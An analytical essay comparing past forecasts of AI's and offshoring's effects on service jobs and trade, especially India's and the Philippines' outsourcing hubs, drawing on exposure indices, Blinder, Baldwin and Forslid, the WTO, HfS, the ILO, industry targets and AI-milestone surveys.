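For the hubs, the most important difference between the forecasts was in how they rated clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked credit authorisers, who check customers' credit before a sale, among the five occupations most suitable for machine learning. Felten and colleagues (2021) ranked credit authorisers, checkers and clerks 15th and procurement clerks seventh. But Webb's scores put office support as a whole below average. An Indian official using the Brookings report, which relied on Webb's scores, could reasonably have worried about the country's programmers and not about its back offices, while Felten's index gave reason to worry about both.

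The researchers also disagreed about scientists and manual workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put animal scientists and archaeologists among the five least suitable occupations, while Webb gave the sciences higher scores than any other group except farming. Roofers and bricklayers were near the bottom of Felten's index, but construction workers were above average on Webb's measure.

Part of this comes from how they defined AI. Webb counted any patent with the right keywords, including patents for controlling engines and robots. Felten and colleagues left out robotics and self-driving vehicles, and all ten of their applications were things that software does with images, sounds, games or text, so a job that consists of lifting things could hardly rank as highly exposed. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used all three measures in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, their study of hiring at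 exposed firms, and noted that each rested on different assumptions about what AI could do. Using all three was sensible because nobody could yet tell which ranking was best.

### What they declined to forecast

None of these researchers said when AI would change the jobs they ranked or how many jobs would disappear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues said they had measured only technical feasibility, not the economic, legal and cultural influences on whether firms adopt machine learning, and they expected to need a new rubric as the technology improved. Mitchell said "We don't know how all of this will play out" in a university press release, which Innovation Toronto reposted as *Machine learning will bring as much change as steam or electricity*. He did predict that jobs involving human interaction would become more valuable because machines couldn't do them.

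Felten and colleagues described themselves as agnostic about whether AI would replace workers or assist them, and about when. In their 2017 draft, however, they asked whether AI would take all the jobs and answered "no", because earlier automation had helped more workers than it replaced. Their index neither supported nor contradicted this argument.

Webb made the strongest prediction. Software and robots had reduced employment in the occupations exposed to them, and his model predicted that AI would do the same to higher-skilled ones. Muro and colleagues reported this but took no position on whether the effects would be good or bad. They cited radiology, where reading images accounts for only two of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists, so better software might even increase the number of radiologists. The press was less careful, and Financial Advisor's *AI Poised To Impact High-Skill U.S. Jobs,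 Including Finance* began by saying that AI was "coming for America's high-paid professions".

Muro and colleagues also wrote that companies were already replacing office and phone workers, translators and customer service staff with AI, but in their figures office support was among the less exposed groups. Readers could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about call centres from different pages of the report.

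### Invention and use

Patents show what people have invented, and test results show how well programs do on tests, but neither shows whether companies use the technology. This was the most serious objection to these methods, and Muro and colleagues largely conceded it, writing that they had not measured adoption.

Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* argued that patents were better evidence than expert opinion because applicants would not pay the fees unless they expected commercial value. This is only moderately convincing, since a company can afford to patent many ideas that it never sells. Webb's results for software and robots are a better defence of patents, because patents for those technologies identified the occupations that later shrank. Those results support using patents to forecast AI's effects only if firms adopt AI in a similar way and use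 it to replace people rather than assist them.

Felten and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in official records. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018) compared their estimates for 2010 to 2015 with the US government's planned updates to its job descriptions. In the 2017 draft, the correlation was only 0.07. The draft also linked greater exposure to lower wages, but in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) they reported a small positive change in wages in affected occupations. For the 2021 index they used job advertisements, and found that employers asked for AI skills much more often in exposed occupations. This is evidence of use, though it mainly shows where firms were hiring people to work with AI. It is little help in judging an occupation such as call handling, where a firm might buy the software and advertise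 fewer jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that machine learning had so far produced small economic effects. They explained that new general-purpose technologies take years or even decades to have large effects, because firms have to reorganise work around them. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since a forecaster can always respond to disappointing results by saying that more time is needed.

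Researchers kept using the ability-based approach after LLMs arrived. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, chose the 2021 index to identify the most exposed American workers. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, returned to the original idea of measuring progress by linking newer AI test results to the same 52 abilities.

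## The view that services would be traded like goods

Before Webb, Felten and the other exposure researchers studied whether machines could do a job, trade economists had spent years studying whether people in other countries could do it. Cheap telecommunications had made this a practical question for office work, and the most optimistic forecasts for poorer countries came from economists who thought people abroad would be able to do more and more office jobs.

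*How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2009), which Frey and Osborne had drawn on, gave the best-known early estimate. It separated personal services from impersonal ones. A taxi driver or a surgeon has to be near the customer, while a call-centre operator or a statistician can deliver the work electronically with little or no loss of quality. The distinction has little to do with skill, as Blinder found almost no correlation between how easily an occupation could be moved offshore and how much education it required (0.08) or how well it paid (0.01).

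Blinder and a research assistant asked up to three questions about each of 817 occupations to judge whether the work could move abroad. They ruled out jobs that had to be done at a particular place in the United States, such as dentistry and farming, which removed 533 occupations. They rated jobs that workers could do away from colleagues, such as programming, as highly offshorable. For all other jobs, they asked whether the whole team could move, as a factory can. Each remaining occupation then got a score of up to 100, with programmers at 100, telemarketers at 95 and bookkeepers at 84. They split customer service representatives equally among four groups, from highly offshorable to impossible to move, because some work by phone and others travel to meet clients.

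Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could move abroad, depending on whether jobs that would be hard to move are counted. Counting only jobs that could clearly move gives 22.2 percent of employment, or 28.9 million jobs. Adding every job that Blinder thought hard to move gives 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million. His own best guess was 26 to 29 percent. The range includes almost all factory jobs, so it is not an estimate for services alone. It is also not a forecast, because it counts jobs that could move, and Blinder expected only a fraction of them to go.

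Blinder knew that his scores were subjective, so he hired a human resources professional to rate the same occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job could move abroad at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent, which Blinder rounded up to 80. A group at Harvard Business School then had 901 MBA students repeat the exercise. The students' scores had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's and put the share of jobs that could move at 21 to 42 percent. Other raters broadly reproduced Blinder's ranking, but the total was more uncertain than his range of 22 to 29 percent implied.

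Blinder assumed that communications would improve steadily, without breakthroughs such as a lifelike hologram of a professor in Bangalore, and that American workers would compete with other people rather than with machines. But telemarketers and bookkeepers, who ranked near the top of his offshorability scale, also ranked near the top of Frey and Osborne's automation scale. Work delivered as a file or over the phone is easy both to move abroad and to give to a computer. Economists were therefore forecasting offshoring and automation for many of the same jobs.

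*How many jobs are onshorable?*, a VoxEU reply to Blinder, objected that services trade runs in both directions. Because services differ greatly from one supplier to another, rich countries would also sell more of them abroad. On this view, governments should help their service exporters compete rather than worry about one-way competition from low-wage countries.

### Three costs that fell in turn

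Blinder mostly took cheaper communication as given. Richard Baldwin, a trade economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, placed it in a longer history in *The Great Convergence* (2016), which Baldwin and Forslid summarise. He describes trade as a way to profit from price differences between countries, held back first by the cost of moving goods, then by the cost of moving know-how, and finally by the cost of moving people.

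Steam power made goods cheap to move in the nineteenth century. Factories could then sell to the whole world, so they grew large and clustered together. Their innovations stayed local because know-how was still hard to move. Incomes per head in the United States and China were fairly similar in 1820, but by 1970 they were almost 20 times higher in the United States.

From the late 1980s, better telecommunications let companies spread production across several countries, and they sent their know-how along with the jobs. Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, taught Mexican workers to make the tails of business jets. A handful of poorer countries industrialised quickly in this way.

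Most services stayed local because bringing people together remained expensive. Baldwin expected digital technology to cut this cost next. An office could then hire someone abroad without anyone travelling, and the gap in wages would make it worthwhile. In *Globots and telemigrants*, Baldwin told the journalist Eshe Nelson that companies in rich countries were unintentionally preparing for this. He argued that once a firm had reorganised for remote work, its managers would realise that people overseas could do some of the same tasks for less.

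Baldwin and Forslid gave real examples of telemigration. A finance director at the accounting firm EY said that an executive assistant in Manila cost about 40 percent as much as one in Australia, where the firm had been paying US$50,000 to US$95,000. On Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, the United States, Australia and the UK bought the most foreign work, and the Philippines, India and Bangladesh sold the most. Baldwin and Forslid also imagined manual work being done from abroad, with cleaners in Kenya steering robots around hotel rooms in Oslo.

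Baldwin and Forslid thought the language barrier was falling fast. When Google asked people to grade translations from 0 to 6, Google Translate's score rose from 3.6 in 2015 to about 5 in 2016, compared with 5.1 for an average human translator. They estimated that about a billion people spoke English well enough to sell services in it online, and that machine translation might double or triple that number. This would help most poor countries, but the benefit to the Philippines was less clear. They attributed the success of its call centres partly to good English, and translation software would give countries without good English the same advantage.

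### The assumption behind "India, not China"

From this history, Baldwin and Forslid concluded in their thought experiment that poor countries would develop by exporting services, which they summed up as "think India, not China". China's economy had grown faster, by 10.3 percent a year from 1990 to 2012 compared with India's 6.7 percent. But they thought the Chinese route was closing, because robot-run factories would be like oil wells, which produce exports but few jobs.

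The argument depends on one piece of algebra. Baldwin and Forslid assume that machines, materials and other inputs cost the same everywhere, so that only labour can be cheaper abroad. Their equation can be written as:

saving from buying abroad = labour's share of total cost × (1 − foreign labour cost ÷ home labour cost)

Labour cost means wages adjusted for how much the workers produce. The saving has to exceed the cost of distance, which covers everything from phone lines to misunderstandings. In the invented example below, foreign labour costs 40 percent as much as labour at home, the same ratio as for EY's assistants. Each row starts from a service that costs 100 to produce at home.

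| Situation | Labour's share of cost | Cost of distance | Saving from buying abroad | Bought abroad? | Wages paid abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the internet | 70% | 50% | 42% | No | 0 |
| Distance gets cheaper | 70% | 20% | 42% | Yes | 28 |
| Software also does most of the work | 25% | 20% | 15% | No | 0 |
| The same, with distance almost free | 25% | 5% | 15% | Yes | 10 |

Baldwin and Forslid assume that services move from the first row to the second, with labour's share of the cost unchanged. In the third row, software also takes over much of the labour, so buying abroad saves less and the firm keeps the work at home. With distance at 20 percent, the firm buys abroad only if labour makes up more than a third of the cost.

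In the fourth row the work still goes abroad, because working at a distance costs so little, but the hub earns 10 in wages instead of 28. The trade figures might look healthy, and the industry would resemble the oil wells to which Baldwin and Forslid compared robot-run factories. So the optimists needed labour's share to hold up, both to keep the work moving abroad and for workers there to gain much from it.

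They acknowledged that if they relaxed this assumption, the result would depend on the balance between the fall in trade costs and the fall in labour's share. They justified the assumption by saying that automation was still mostly happening in factories. That was a fair description of 2019, but other parts of the paper suggest it was a less reliable guide to the future. They wrote that machine learning had made many more service tasks automatable, and they cited an industry network's warning that office automation would affect offshore services. Their favourite example of a falling trade cost, machine translation, also automates a service that people used to sell.

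### Software robots in rich-country offices

In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), whose title combines globalisation and robotics, Baldwin forecast that software he called "white-collar robots" would replace office workers in rich countries while telemigrants competed for the jobs that remained. He told Nelson that many office jobs existed because somebody had to open the email or answer the phone and work out what the customer wanted. Computers had recently learned to do some of that. He pointed to law firms, where software could already search hundreds of documents for patterns, as young lawyers used to.

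Baldwin expected jobs to disappear faster than new ones were created for at least a few years, and called himself "a pessimist in the short run, an optimist in the long run". He did not expect mass unemployment. He thought some paralegals would become Uber drivers, and that AI would also create jobs partway between nurse and doctor or between paralegal and lawyer, because it would give people with average skills some of the abilities of experts.

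This forecast is in tension with the one for poor countries. If a program can answer a customer's email in London, it can also answer email that a London firm would have outsourced to Manila. Baldwin might reply that telemigrants, being people, can do everything an office worker can except be physically present, so they would take the work that software couldn't do. That defence is reasonable as long as there is a lot of such work. But the growth of the hubs then depends on how quickly software improves, which the thought experiment holds constant.

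### The WTO puts numbers on it

The WTO's extra 2 percentage points of trade growth a year came from three changes to its baseline, which the WTO's *World Trade Report 2018* (2018) explains:

- Robots and AI take over tasks from workers, which raises productivity by an average of 1.25 percent a year.
- Companies use more computing and information services. These had grown from about 2.5 to 5 percent of the inputs that firms buy over the previous 15 years, and the economists assumed that their share would double again.
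- Trade becomes cheaper because of faster customs, better logistics, easier credit and contract enforcement, and better translation.

World trade grew by 3.3 percent a year to 2030 in the baseline and by 5.2 or 5.3 percent with the three changes. Over 15 years, the extra 2 points or so a year would make world trade about a third larger than in the baseline. The Reuters headline, *WTO sees tech adding one third to annual trade by 2030* (Miles 2018), was therefore about right. But the article quoted Azevêdo, the head of the WTO, attributing the whole gain to falling trade costs, although his economists had traced part of it to firms' greater use of computing services.

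The two growth figures come from two scenarios the economists ran. In the first, trade costs fall equally everywhere and poorer countries do not catch up. In the second, countries that lag in technology partly catch up with the better performers. Developing countries' share of world exports rises from 46 percent in 2015 to 51 percent by 2030 in the first scenario and to 57 percent in the second. The 57 percent forecast therefore depends on poorer countries adopting the technology quickly.

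Services reach about 25 percent of world trade by 2030 in both scenarios, compared with about 21 percent in the baseline, mainly because the economists cut trade costs more for services than for goods. In computing and business services, trade costs fall by just over 1.2 percent a year, about twice as fast as for machinery, and more than half of that fall comes from lower language barriers. The economists used trade data to estimate how much the lack of a shared language adds to trade costs between two countries, then assumed that translation software would halve that amount. Much of the forecast growth in services trade therefore depends on this assumption.

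In the model, India gains the most from this relative to its baseline. Services make up 39 or 40 percent of its exports by 2030, compared with 31 percent in 2016 and 33 percent in the baseline. The economists did not model the Philippines separately, but services' share of Southeast Asia's exports rises only from 20 to 22 percent. They also found that heavier use of computing services would make exports of those services less concentrated in the countries that already sold the most, because the biggest users would produce more at home and buy from a wider range of suppliers.

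The WTO's economists let labour's share of income fall at its historical pace, about 2 percentage points a decade, with faster changes in some sectors and countries. Baldwin and Forslid had assumed that labour's share of costs in services would stay the same. A fall of 3 points over 15 years would lower the saving in the invented example above only from 42 to about 40 percent. The WTO's economists called their approach conservative because they expected robots and AI to speed up the change. Their forecast for services therefore also depends on automation staying gradual.

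Baldwin and Forslid expected automation to bring factory production back to the countries where customers live. The WTO's economists found no such reshoring in their model, even when they simulated automation alone. De Backer and Flaig did find some in a similar exercise in 2017. According to the WTO, the results differed partly because De Backer and Flaig treated digital technology as a general rise in productivity and, in their combined scenario, assumed that higher energy prices would make trade more expensive.

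The WTO remained optimistic in later work. In 2019 it extended its horizon to 2040 and projected that services could make up about a third of world trade by that year. The WTO's *The impact of digital technologies on developing countries' trade* (2020) kept the 2030 horizon and projected a gain for developing countries of 2.5 percentage points in annual trade growth.

### The evidence from eBay

Most of the evidence for these forecasts came from the past growth of India and the Philippines. That growth shows that services can support a large export industry, but not how AI would affect it. The best direct evidence about AI came from eBay. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu studied what happened when eBay introduced a new translation system. eBay rolled the system out for one pair of languages at a time, including Spanish and English, according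 to the NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*.

The new system was introduced in stages, which made a fair comparison possible. In 2014 it began translating between English and Spanish for buyers in Latin America. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu compared American sellers' exports to those countries before and after the change, and used exports to countries without the system to estimate what would have happened anyway.

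The researchers found that the system increased exports on the platform by 10.9 percent. In MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, one of them says the effect on trade in the goods they studied was the same as making the world 26 percent smaller. The effect also varied between groups of sales as one would expect if it came from cheaper translation.

This is much better evidence than the opinions and extrapolations behind most forecasts of the time. It showed that language was a barrier to trade and that AI could lower it in practice, which supported the WTO's choice to treat translation as a large source of savings. It did not show that the cost of the language barrier would fall by half.

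The eBay study was also about goods. Better translation might matter even more for services, because a buyer in Mexico needs to understand a camera listing only once, whereas a telemigrant in an American office has to understand colleagues all day. But translating the listing does not replace the seller, who still has to supply the camera. In services, the software that makes it easier to hire a foreign worker may also be able to do some of the work, and the eBay study could not measure that effect.

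### Who would get the jobs

The World Bank published its main study of the subject, *At Your Service?* (Nayyar, Hallward-Driemeier and Davies, 2021), in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released. The study responded to a worry that the economist Dani Rodrik calls premature de-industrialisation, which is that poor countries have less scope than before to grow rich by moving people into factories (Conversable Economist, *The Prospects for Services-Led Development*, 2021). It asked what services could do instead, whereas the usual response was to call for more factories.

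Nayyar and colleagues were hopeful about services, but more guarded than Baldwin and Forslid. Manufacturing had both raised productivity and created many jobs for people with little education, and they thought any one part of the service sector was less likely to do both. They expected services to offer more if new technology reduced the trade-off between productivity and such jobs, and if the most productive services could grow in countries without much manufacturing.

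Baldwin and Forslid had noticed part of the same problem. A farm worker can be useful in a clothing factory almost immediately, but coding or managing projects for foreign clients takes years of education. India had an unusual head start. In 2000 it spent 86 percent of its GDP per head on each university student and 14 percent on each primary school pupil, while China spent about the same share on both. Baldwin and Forslid advised governments to focus less on factories and equipment and more on cities, people and training. They also accepted that a country may need longer to build skills than to build factories.

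The Philippine industry, their other success story, illustrates the trade-off. By 2016 it produced about 7 percent of the country's GDP, and its 1.1 million employees typically earned twice the national average, but they made up less than 3 percent of the country's workers.

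## The view that automation would shrink the offshore service hubs

Some forecasters expected software to take over the work that had made India and the Philippines successful. Baldwin and Forslid instead thought the two countries showed other poor countries how to develop.

On this view, offshoring is a stage between doing work in the office and leaving it to software, because a company has to do much of the work of specifying a program before it can send work abroad. Suppose an insurer in Ohio wants people in Manila to process its claims. It can no longer rely on clerks who know what to do because they have sat next to each other for years. It has to scan the paper, write down every step, decide which cases go to a supervisor and agree on measures of speed and accuracy. The hub then produces thousands of examples of a request and the correct response, the kind of data used to train machine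 learning models.

Low wages protect a hub from automation only for a while. In an invented example, a claim costs $10 to process in Ohio and $4 in Manila. Software that can do it for $6 is cheaper than the clerk in Ohio, but Manila keeps the work until the software's price falls below $4. Software gets cheaper and wages in a successful hub tend to rise, so software should eventually become the cheaper option. A hub could therefore grow quickly until shortly before it shrinks, which makes its past growth a poor guide to its future. For the same reason, the argument is hard to refute unless the forecaster gives a date.

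KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on outsourcing, made a version of this case in *Bots in the back office* (2016). It argued that rising labour costs worldwide were making outsourced office work unsustainable just as machines were becoming able to replace workers as well as assist them.

Optimists and pessimists about services trade both started from the falling cost of handling information. Baldwin and Forslid, on the optimistic side, assumed that labour's share of the cost would hold steady. Pessimists reply that the investments that make it cheaper to provide services from a distance also reduce the labour needed. For example, scanning a claim makes it cheaper to process either in Manila or with software.

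The weak point in the pessimists' argument is that written instructions are never complete. Callers give the wrong policy number, lose their temper or ask for something the instructions don't cover, and a person can usually cope. If software takes the simple cases, the hub still has the awkward ones, so a forecaster has to estimate what share of the work they make up.

### The HfS forecasts

HfS Research quantified the argument in the summer of 2016. It said outsourcing companies had already made most of the savings available from cheap labour, but clients still wanted lower prices, so the companies would turn to automation next. HfS expected them to adopt it faster than their clients because they could sell the same automated process to many clients, while a single client might not find it worthwhile to automate that process for itself. Indian firms could then keep their contracts with fewer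 Indian workers.

There were early signs of this. domain-b reported that Vishal Sikka, chief executive of the Indian outsourcing company Infosys, told investors that automation had removed the need for 1,100 jobs in the last quarter of 2015. At that rate, one large company would need 4,400 fewer jobs a year, while HfS expected India as a whole to lose about 128,000 low-skilled jobs a year.

HfS divided the industry's workers into three classes. Low-skilled workers do entry-level tasks that follow a set process and need little independent judgement, while medium- and high-skilled workers solve more complicated problems and work more independently. In the likely scenario, low-skilled jobs worldwide would fall by 30 percent over five years, while medium-skilled jobs would rise by 8 percent and high-skilled jobs by 56 percent, for a net loss of 9 percent, or 1.4 million jobs.

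HfS shared the details of its method only with subscribers, but the jobs identity gives an idea of what a 30 percent fall in routine jobs would require. If demand for routine work grew by 5 percent a year, it would be 28 percent higher after five years, so automation would have to cut the labour needed for each unit of work by about 45 percent. That is a lot to expect in five years from programs that replay a clerk's keystrokes. HfS called its forecast conservative, but the overall fall of 9 percent looks modest only because growth in skilled work offsets most of the loss of routine jobs.

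The July 2016 forecast for individual countries, from HfS Research, ran to 2021:

| Country | Low-skilled jobs | Medium- and high-skilled jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −640,000 (−28%) | +160,000 (+14%) | −14% |
| United States | −770,000 (−33%) | +173,000 (+7%) | −12% |
| United Kingdom | −200,000 (−27%) | +131,000 (+16%) | −4% |
| Philippines | least affected | +48%, from a low base | +8% |

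India and the United States had many low-skilled workers who never spoke to a customer, such as those processing documents or supporting computer systems. HfS expected automation to consolidate this work among fewer people. Britain's large call-centre industry gave it some protection. The Philippines had phone support, healthcare work that involved a lot of personal contact, and a reputation for good service at a low price. HfS quoted the head of a call centre who believed that staff who "touch the customer in a valuable way" could not lose their jobs to automation.

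The Philippine forecast depends heavily on that belief. Suppose 300,000 of the industry's one million Philippine workers were medium- or high-skilled. Growth of 48 percent in that group would add 144,000 jobs. For total employment to rise by 8 percent, the other 700,000 workers could lose only 64,000 jobs, or 9 percent. If they lost jobs at India's rate of 28 percent, the Philippine industry would shrink by about 5 percent.

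HfS Research updated the forecast in 2017, using a survey of 400 executives and data from industry associations and governments. *Automation to impact 750,000 low skilled Indian jobs* forecast that the worldwide industry would shrink from 16 million workers to 14.8 million by 2022, a fall of 7.5 percent. It predicted no change for the UK, another rise for the Philippines, and falls of around 10 percent for India and the United States.

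*Automation to take away 7 lakh low-skilled IT jobs by 2022* (domain-b, 2017) gives the Indian figures in more detail (a lakh is 100,000). Low-skilled jobs would fall from 2.4 million in 2016 to 1.7 million in 2022, while medium-skilled jobs would rise from 900,000 to 1 million and high-skilled jobs from 320,000 to 510,000. The total would fall from 3.65 million to 3.2 million, which is closer to 12 percent than 10. The forecast loss would have been larger if HfS had not assumed that 30 percent of workers would retrain and move up to medium- or high-skilled jobs.

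HfS also reversed its longer-term outlook. In 2016 its chief executive, Phil Fersht, wrote that the next five years would be painful for India but the five after that might be better, as companies came to want more human skills. In 2017 he wrote that the next five years were manageable and the following five would be much more challenging. He gave no figures for that later period, when LLMs arrived. Employment was forecast to fall by 2021 or 2022, but in India it rose. By 2020 the members of the industry's association employed over 4 million people, according to NASSCOM (2020).

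### The ILO study

The ILO's 2016 study, by Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh, made no allowance for growth in demand. Chang and Huynh applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to wage workers, and their overall figure of 56 percent at high risk concealed wide differences between the five countries. The slides for ILO's *ASEAN in Transformation* give a figure for each country and for one of its important industries:

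| Country | Wage workers at high risk | Industry | Workers in it at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 70% | Garments | 86% |
| Cambodia | 57% | Garments | 88% |
| Indonesia | 56% | Retail | 85% |
| Philippines | 49% | Call centres and other BPO | 89% |
| Thailand | 44% | Motor vehicles | 73% |

The Philippines was among the countries with a lower overall risk of automation, but its call centres had the highest risk of the five industries. A government that had counted on call-centre jobs to make up for a lack of factories would have seen them rated as risky as sewing jobs.

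The 89 percent is odd because Frey and Osborne had put American customer service representatives below the high-risk line. But receptionists scored 0.96 and telephone operators 0.97, almost as high as telemarketers. A call-centre agent could plausibly be classified with any of these, and national surveys often record occupations only in broad groups. So the figure probably depends partly on how statisticians classify agents. If most had been coded as customer service representatives, the industry could have ranked near the bottom of the table without any change in what machines could do.

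### Why the two studies disagreed about phone work

HfS was mostly considering robotic process automation, which works on forms and databases where information always appears in the same place. It could copy a claim number between two systems but could not understand an angry caller. The ILO based its figures on Frey and Osborne's work, which allowed for whatever machine learning might do with enough data, and call centres have plenty of recordings to train on.

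HfS also looked five years ahead and the ILO a decade or two, so Philippine call centres could have grown until 2021 and shrunk by 2036 without contradicting either. Both could be right even for the same year, because HfS forecast employment and the ILO estimated exposure to automation.

There is still disagreement about whether talking to customers is hard for a machine. HfS treated conversation as a skill that software lacked, but an agent who resets passwords all day does little of the negotiating, persuading and caring that Frey and Osborne thought hard for machines. HfS was surely right about the software on sale in 2016. But its reason for thinking Filipino workers were safe would apply only until software could hold a conversation, and it gave no estimate of when that would be.

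Some readers of its forecast were sceptical at the time. One commented that medical transcription, or typing up what doctors dictate, had been a huge business in India and the Philippines a couple of years earlier, but that new healthcare technology had since changed this. The comment is only an anecdote, but it concerns work that began as speech.

### The same argument about factories

The idea that technology would erode the advantage of cheap labour was more familiar from manufacturing. In *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and Developing Economies* (2018), the economist Dani Rodrik made the general argument that new technologies mostly favour skilled workers, so countries with many unskilled workers lose some of their advantage in labour-intensive products.

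Rodrik also argued that cheap labour is less of an advantage in global value chains, in which companies split the making of a product between several countries. The companies that run these chains demand precision and consistent quality, and suppliers often need particular machines to provide them. A poor country therefore has less room than in the past to make up for old equipment by employing more people at low wages.

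Rodrik was writing mainly about goods, but his reasoning applies fairly easily to service hubs. A bank that wants every payment checked within seconds and by the same rules may have no use for a larger team of cheaper clerks. He did not forecast how many jobs would disappear or when, so his argument can be judged only on the direction and cause of the change.

A stronger claim was that robots would bring factory work back to rich countries. The ILO study included this possibility. More than nine million people in the five countries, most of them women, made textiles, clothing and footwear. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016) reported that exports could grow more slowly as Europe and the United States took production back, and that the social consequences could be worst in Cambodia and Viet Nam. Trade figures had so far shown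 little sign of production returning.

Baldwin and Forslid largely agreed with the pessimists about factories but treated services as an exception. The pessimists thought automation would shrink offshore office work too, possibly faster, because an office can install a program without building anything.

### The industries' reply

The hubs' associations responded with growth targets. These were partly plans and partly advertising, since the associations wanted to attract clients, investors and graduates. HfS and KPMG also had commercial interests, as both sold research or advice to companies considering automation.

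Nasscom, the Indian IT industry association, published its main forecast with McKinsey in October 2015. Firstpost's *Indian IT & services industry on track to reach $225 billion* (2015) gives the target as $200–225 billion in revenue by 2020 and $350 billion by 2025. McKinsey called $225 billion realistic, with a base case of $175 billion and an aggressive case of $300 billion, according to Business Insider India's *A whopping $225 bn revenues by 2020*. A minister had already quoted the $225 billion figure to the Parliament of India from an earlier Nasscom study. The Hans India's *20 lakh new IT jobs in 5 years* (2015) reported a forecast of 2 million new jobs in five years.

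Nasscom expected India to add 2 million jobs by 2020, and nine months later HfS expected it to lose 480,000 by 2021. The two forecasts covered almost the same workers and years but differed by nearly 2.5 million jobs.

Nasscom defended its position in May 2017, when newspapers were reporting mass layoffs. Its *Jobs and Skills* (2017) rejected those reports and said that automation was removing some jobs and creating others, with a positive net effect because the industry was growing. Nasscom now expected 2.5 to 3 million new jobs by 2025. In terms of the jobs identity, it expected demand to grow faster than automation reduced the need for labor.

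Nasscom's own figures made 2.5 to 3 million new jobs and $350 billion in revenue by 2025 look difficult to reach. The industry had added 170,000 jobs in the latest financial year, and Nasscom acknowledged that hiring was slowing gently. Adding 2.5 to 3 million in eight years would take 310,000 to 375,000 a year, roughly double the current rate. Revenue had been growing by about $10 billion a year, which would take it from $154 billion in 2017 to about $234 billion in 2025. Nasscom also showed a chart in which revenue growth depended less and less on headcount, close to what HfS was forecasting. Inc42's *Indian IT Industry To Reach $191 Bn Mark In FY20* (2020) gives an estimate of about $191 billion for the industry's revenue in the 2020 financial year, above McKinsey's base case and below its realistic one.

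A few months after the HfS and ILO forecasts, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) launched a plan to reach 1.8 million employees and close to $39 billion in revenue by 2022, according to GMA News' *IT-BPM industry aspires to generate $39B in revenue by 2022*. Even HfS's optimistic forecast of an 8 percent rise would have meant fewer than 1.1 million workers in 2021, far below the industry's target. IBPAP expected 73 percent of the new jobs to be in mid- to high-value work, which suggests it partly accepted the pessimists' premise that simple work had a limited future and was counting on workers to move into higher-value work.

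IBPAP lowered its targets in November 2020 to between 1.37 and 1.43 million employees and $27.9–29.1 billion in revenue. FinTech Alliance.PH's *IBPAP outlines strategy roadmap for 2022* attributes the change mainly to the pandemic, but the pandemic explains only part of it. The industry employed about 1.3 million people in 2020 and expected no growth that year, so it was probably about that size when the pandemic began. Steady growth from 1.1 million in 2016 towards the planned 1.8 million would have brought it to about 1.4 million by the end of 2019. It was therefore already behind its plan, though still growing much faster than HfS had forecast. The industry passed the lowered job target in 2021, as Newsbytes.PH reported, and had 1.57 million workers in 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *ITBPM 2022 revenues hit $32.5 B; jobs reach 1.57 M* (2023).

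## Whether forecasters foresaw what AI could do, and when

Forecasts about jobs and trade rested on assumptions about what software would be able to do. HfS assumed it could not hold a conversation, and Baldwin and Forslid assumed it would take over little of the work in services. Machine-learning researchers had predicted when software would gain some of these abilities, so their forecasts are the easiest to check.

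### The researchers' dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, just before HfS and the ILO published their forecasts. Each of 32 milestones went to a random group of at least 24 people, who estimated when it would become feasible. They gave either the chance that it would be feasible by a certain year or the year by which it would have a certain chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

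The third column below gives a year by which AI could do the task, so the true date may be earlier.

| Task | Median forecast | AI could do it by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | About on time |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2023 | About on time |
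| Do a telephone banking operator's job | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2026 | At least 24 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 | About 33 years early |

The evidence for translation and code comes from early 2023, when Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs*, told people rating job tasks to assume that an LLM could at least halve the time needed to translate text or write code, with no loss of quality. Software may have reached the translation milestone sooner, since Google's graders scored its system almost level with human translators in 2016. The programming milestone was slightly harder than what LLMs did, because it required a system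 to work out a sorting program from a description and a few examples, whereas LLMs were trained on many copies of such programs.

In 2023, Frey and Osborne reappraised their own forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), describing LLMs as answering questions and writing essays in a strikingly human way.

The telephone banking milestone matters most to Manila and is the hardest to score. It required a machine to serve callers as well as human operators do, including on one-off requests, without annoying them more. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in *Labor market impacts of AI* that customer service representatives had the second-highest share of tasks covered by Claude of any American occupation, and that their main tasks increasingly appeared in requests sent by companies' own software. This is evidence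 that firms are building such systems, but it does not show that callers were as satisfied. The forecast date of 2024 is plausible and could easily be off by a few years. HfS's assumption that talking to customers was safe from software therefore held for its own five-year horizon but not much longer.

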